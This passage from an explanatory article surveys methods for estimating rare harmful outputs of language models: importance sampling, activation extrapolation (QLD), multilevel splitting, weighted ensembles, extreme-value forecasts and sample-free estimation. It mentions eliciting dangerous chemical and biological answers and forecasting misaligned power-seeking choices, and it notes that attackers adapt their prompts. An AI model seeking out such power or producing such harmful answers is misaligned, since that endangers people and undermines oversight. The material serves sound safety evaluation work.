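$$\Pr_{x \sim p}[M(x)=t] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbb{1}[M(x)=t]\right] .$$

Suppose a model outputs the target only when the last two tokens are a particular pair, and each token appears in its place independently in one of every 1,000 inputs, so the true probability is one in a million. A tester who makes each token appear half the time gets a hit on a quarter of the inputs. Each hit has a weight of $(0.001/0.5)^2$, or 4 in a million, so the estimate averages one in a million. After 300 inputs the typical error is 10%. Plain sampling would need about 100 million inputs to be as accurate.

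Wu and Hilton's two methods use gradients to choose which tokens to favour. The gradients show how strongly each possible token would raise the target's logit. The first method treats every position separately and multiplies a token's probability by $e^{s/T}$, where $s$ is the token's average effect on the logit and $T$ sets how strongly the method favours tokens that raise the logit. It can miss outputs that depend on a combination of tokens, such as one that requires the last two tokens to match. The second method takes a random walk through whole inputs. At each step it proposes a replacement for one token, then accepts or rejects it so that the walk visits inputs in proportion to $p(x)\,e^{M_t(x)/T}$, where $M_t(x)$ is the target's logit.

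The correction makes the estimate right on average, but it can still be too low most of the time. Suppose a second pair of tokens, just as rare as the first, also triggers the output, so that the true probability is two in a million. In the tester's distribution, the second pair appears about once in four million inputs, with a weight of about 4. A sample of 300 inputs will almost certainly miss it, and the tester will report one in a million with an apparent error of 10%.

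### Extrapolating from activations

The other family of methods estimates the event's probability without finding an input that triggers it. The tester runs ordinary random inputs and records the model's activations, here the 512 numbers from which the model calculates the logits. The tester then fits a distribution to these activations and works out how often activations drawn from it would make the target's logit the highest. The simplest version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

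Wu and Hilton's main version, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), rescales the activations so that all directions are uncorrelated and vary equally. It then finds the shortest path from the average activation to the target region, and splits every activation into a part along the direction of that path and a remainder. It combines each part along that direction with each remainder, including those from different inputs. This turns 65,536 activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that land in the target region.

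Multiplying the failure rates of two pumps works for the same reason, since both calculations predict joint events that the data may not contain. The gain is largest if the event depends equally on the two parts, and there is no gain if it depends on only one. In a simple Gaussian example from Wu and Hilton with equal dependence, detecting an event with probability $P$ takes about $P^{-1/2}$ samples instead of $P^{-1}$, or 10,000 instead of 100 million for $P = 10^{-8}$.

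As with the pumps, the estimate is only as reliable as the assumption that the parts are independent, and rescaling guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. Suppose each part is $+10$ on one input in 2,000, $-10$ on another one in 2,000, and near zero on the rest, and the model outputs the target only if the two parts add up to more than 15. QLD would estimate a probability of one in 4 million. The parts would be uncorrelated if they never took extreme values on the same input, and the true probability would then be zero. They would also be uncorrelated if they always took extreme values together, with independent signs, and the true probability would then be one in 4,000.

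Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that QLD tends to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton found that using many more runs improved QLD's accuracy at first, but it then levelled off and remained less accurate than importance sampling.

### Which family won

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $\hat P$ of a true probability $P$ by the Itakura–Saito loss,

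$$\frac{P}{\hat P} - \ln\frac{P}{\hat P} - 1 ,$$

which is zero for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. They also report squared errors of the logarithm, which convert into a typical factor by which each method was off:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single guess for all tokens | 13 | 14 | 14 |
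| Bell curve fitted to the logit gap | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| QLD | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

The comparison uses the single guess instead of plain sampling, which would return zero for nearly every token. Importance sampling did best on average under both scores, and the random walk did best on the largest model, probably because tokens interact more in that model.

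So access to the model's internals did help, although a typical error of a factor of five is large, and even that figure understates the error to expect in practice. The methods often returned zero, which neither score can handle, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula, $a\hat P^c + b$, fitted to the true probabilities of the other tokens. Nobody estimating a real failure probability would have those true probabilities. The comparison also leaves out search methods that use only a model's outputs, so it doesn't establish that the gradients were necessary.

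Importance sampling can also fail completely where other methods succeed. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that gives a particular output is infeasible, but anyone who knows that the outputs behave like random numbers can easily calculate the probability.

### Multilevel splitting

Parulekar and Liu took a third approach, multilevel splitting, which breaks one rare event into a series of common ones. If $s$ measures how close the model is to the target output, and the levels $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K$ end at the event itself, then

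$$\Pr(s \ge L_K) = \Pr(s \ge L_1)\,\prod_{k=2}^{K} \Pr(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1}) .$$

Seven levels that each keep a tenth of the population give one in 10 million.

Their version works on activations, and $s$ is the target's logit minus the highest of the others. The program starts with a population of activations from a fitted distribution and sets a level of $s$ that some of them reach. It discards the rest and replaces them with copies of the survivors. It then moves the copies in small random steps that keep them above the level and plausible under the fitted distribution. It repeats this with higher levels until the level reaches zero, then multiplies the fractions that survived at each level.

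This avoids QLD's recombination but shares its basic problem, because the fitted distribution also treats the rescaled directions as independent. But the distribution has heavier tails than a bell curve, which made a large difference when Parulekar and Liu tuned the method. Some of the activations the method reaches may also not correspond to any possible text.

To compare methods that sometimes return zero, they scored each estimate by

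$$\int_{P}^{\hat P} (t-P)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt ,$$

weighted so that rare and common events count about equally. The small number $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty for an estimate of zero finite. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0$ this is the Itakura–Saito loss, and with $\alpha = 1.5$ it penalises estimates that are ten times too high and ten times too low almost equally. Like the Itakura–Saito loss, it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting an honest estimate.

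On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, with $\alpha = 1.5$ and no adjustment based on the true probabilities, multilevel splitting beat every other method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. Importance sampling frequently returned zero for the rarest tokens. With $\alpha = 2$, QLD did better than multilevel splitting because its overestimates avoided the heavy penalty for estimates that are too low. A team worried about underestimates could instead multiply multilevel splitting's less biased estimates by a safety factor, but the factor would have to be large because the method's errors vary more from token to token than QLD's.

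The true probabilities in this benchmark are uncertain for rare tokens. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, which gives a chance error of 48%. That is still small compared with the methods' errors.

### Steering the sampling of whole answers

Harm usually takes a whole answer rather than a single token, which would be easy to filter out. Models in use normally pick their tokens at random, so the same prompt can lead to many answers. Several studies in 2026 therefore fixed the prompt and estimated how often the answer is harmful. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses importance sampling and proposes successive edits to an answer, much as Wu and Hilton's random walk did with inputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tests importance sampling on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful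 requests. Its estimates from 1,000 answers per request mostly agreed with counts from 10,000, but 10,000 answers are too few to check probabilities much below one in 10,000.

A good distribution to sample from is hard to find. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that the ideal guide would give, after every token, the probability that the event will still happen. Before the first token, this probability is the number the tester wants to estimate. Learning the guide from examples is no easier, because if the event has probability $\mu$, ordinary sampling produces only one example per $1/\mu$ answers.

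*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by sampling only from the original model. The method, which comes from physics simulations, starts many answers at once and gives them equal weights that add up to 1. At regular intervals it sorts the unfinished answers into groups, copies or drops answers until every group has about the same number, and divides each group's total weight among its new members. The estimate is the total weight of the answers that end in the event.

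Suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished answers look suspicious, and one in 100 suspicious answers ends in harm. Plain sampling would finish the 10 once each and probably produce no harmful answer. The weighted ensemble continues 500 copies of those 10, each with a weight of 0.00002. About five end in harm, which gives the correct estimate of one in 10,000.

The groups can be based on anything, including the model's internal activations. Liu and colleagues grouped answers first by their activations and later by the score of a program that rates harmfulness. They prove that the estimate is right on average however bad the groups are. Poor groups only make it noisier, whereas QLD gives a wrong answer if its assumption about the activations is false. It is therefore safer to use the activations to decide where to sample than to calculate the probability from them.

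The measured gains were modest. In one test, a model with 33 million parameters continued a children's story, and the event was a toxic continuation. A count over about a million continuations put its probability at 1.24 in 100,000. The best versions of the weighted ensemble, with 14,336 samples per run, averaged within 5% of this over 40 runs. Such close agreement was partly luck, because single runs varied by about 2 in 100,000, more than the probability itself, and the reference count contained only about 13 toxic stories. Efficiency is a more informative measure. Each sample from the best version was worth about two plain samples. With grouping by the harmfulness score alone, each was worth only 0.38, so the gain over plain sampling depended on the activations. By the same calculation, the two importance-sampling methods in the comparison also did worse than plain sampling on this prompt.

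Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B on StrongREJECT with 1,024 samples per run. For three prompts whose harmful answers had measured probabilities of 3.8%, 2.6% and 0.25%, the average estimates were off by 16%, 14% and 26%. On the first two prompts, plain sampling with the same budget would have varied about as much from run to run as the weighted ensemble did. On the third, the weighted ensemble varied less than half as much as plain sampling would have, but five runs are too few to be confident of the advantage.

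### Forecasts from the riskiest prompts

A company also needs to know how a model behaves across many different prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how the risk from the worst prompt grows with the number of prompts. For each prompt they measured the elicitation probability, the chance that an answer shows the unwanted behaviour. In most of their tests the behaviour was one specific harmful answer, whose probability they could calculate from the model's token probabilities without sampling.

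Extreme-value theory describes how the largest values in a sample behave. It suggests that if $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, then for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx c\,n^{-k} .$$

Jones and colleagues fitted $c$ and $k$ to the ten riskiest prompts in a small test, then extrapolated to larger numbers of prompts. If $Q$ is one in a million for $n = 100$ and one in 10,000 for $n = 1{,}000$, then $-\ln Q$ shrinks by a third with every tenfold increase in $n$, and the forecast for $Q$ is 0.2% for 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for 100,000.

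They tested this on prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close. Since the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the prompts instead of only the riskiest.

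The forecasts also worked for misaligned choices, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions under different system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). But ten prompts are few to forecast from, and the largest test was at most 1,000 times the size of the sample used for the forecast. Extrapolating to billions of requests assumes that the same curve continues far beyond that range.

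### Estimates that use no samples

Wu and Hilton worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that has since aimed to match or beat sampling by reasoning from a network's weights. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the idea with a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this can multiply the three probabilities and get $10^{-18}$. The post's figure of about three million samples for this method is optimistic, because a million samples per condition would miss at least one of the three about 75% of the time, making the product zero. With 100 million per condition, the error would be about 17%, and the method would still need only a tiny fraction of the samples required to estimate the probability by counting catastrophes. But if 1% of the occurrences of each condition came from a cause common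 to all three, the true probability would be about $10^{-8}$, ten billion times the estimate.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that avoids assuming independence, in a simpler kind of network. The algorithm starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, approximate means, covariances and higher-order relations between the activations, without running the network on any input. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it used about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. Its typical error was below 30% for events with a probability of about 2 in a million, which is about a hundredth of the lowest probability that many samples could detect. It still did better than the alternatives for events nearly a hundred times rarer than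 that.

These networks were untrained and had random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), acknowledges that training can make the higher-order relations that the algorithm leaves out important. ARC hopes to give the algorithm extra information gathered during training, but the result so far provides little evidence about language models.

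### Rarity, model size and changed inputs

Researchers have checked these estimates for rarer events in small models than in large ones. They have tested them down to one in a billion on transformers with four layers, about one in 100,000 on a model with 33 million parameters, and one in 400 on a model with 8 billion. Jones and colleagues worked with larger commercial models, but they checked forecasts of the worst prompt's risk, and mostly measured that risk as the probability of one fixed answer. Checks on larger models stop at more common events because of the compute required. Confirming a probability of one in a million to within 10% takes about 100 million runs, which require little compute on a tiny transformer but a great deal on a frontier model.

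None of these studies tested an estimate after the inputs changed. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and real ones come from the same distribution, and they note that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. Liu and colleagues did test a change in the definition of harm, by lowering the harmfulness threshold after sampling. The importance-sampling estimates became up to 61% too low, because those methods had concentrated their sampling on outputs above the old threshold. Weighted ensembles that used activations stayed within about 3%.

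Wu and Hilton nevertheless give changes in the inputs as their main reason for studying rare outputs. An input that appears once in a billion random draws may appear every time if an attacker chooses it. They suggest estimating the probability over a distribution wide enough to include every input the model could meet in use. As in fuzz testing, the tester must then multiply the estimate by $c$, the largest factor by which any input is more likely in use than in the test. Such a wide distribution would make $c$ very large. If $c$ were $10^{12}$, guaranteeing at most one failure in 1,000 uses would require showing that the test probability is below $10^{-15}$, a millionth of the smallest probability in Wu and Hilton's benchmark.
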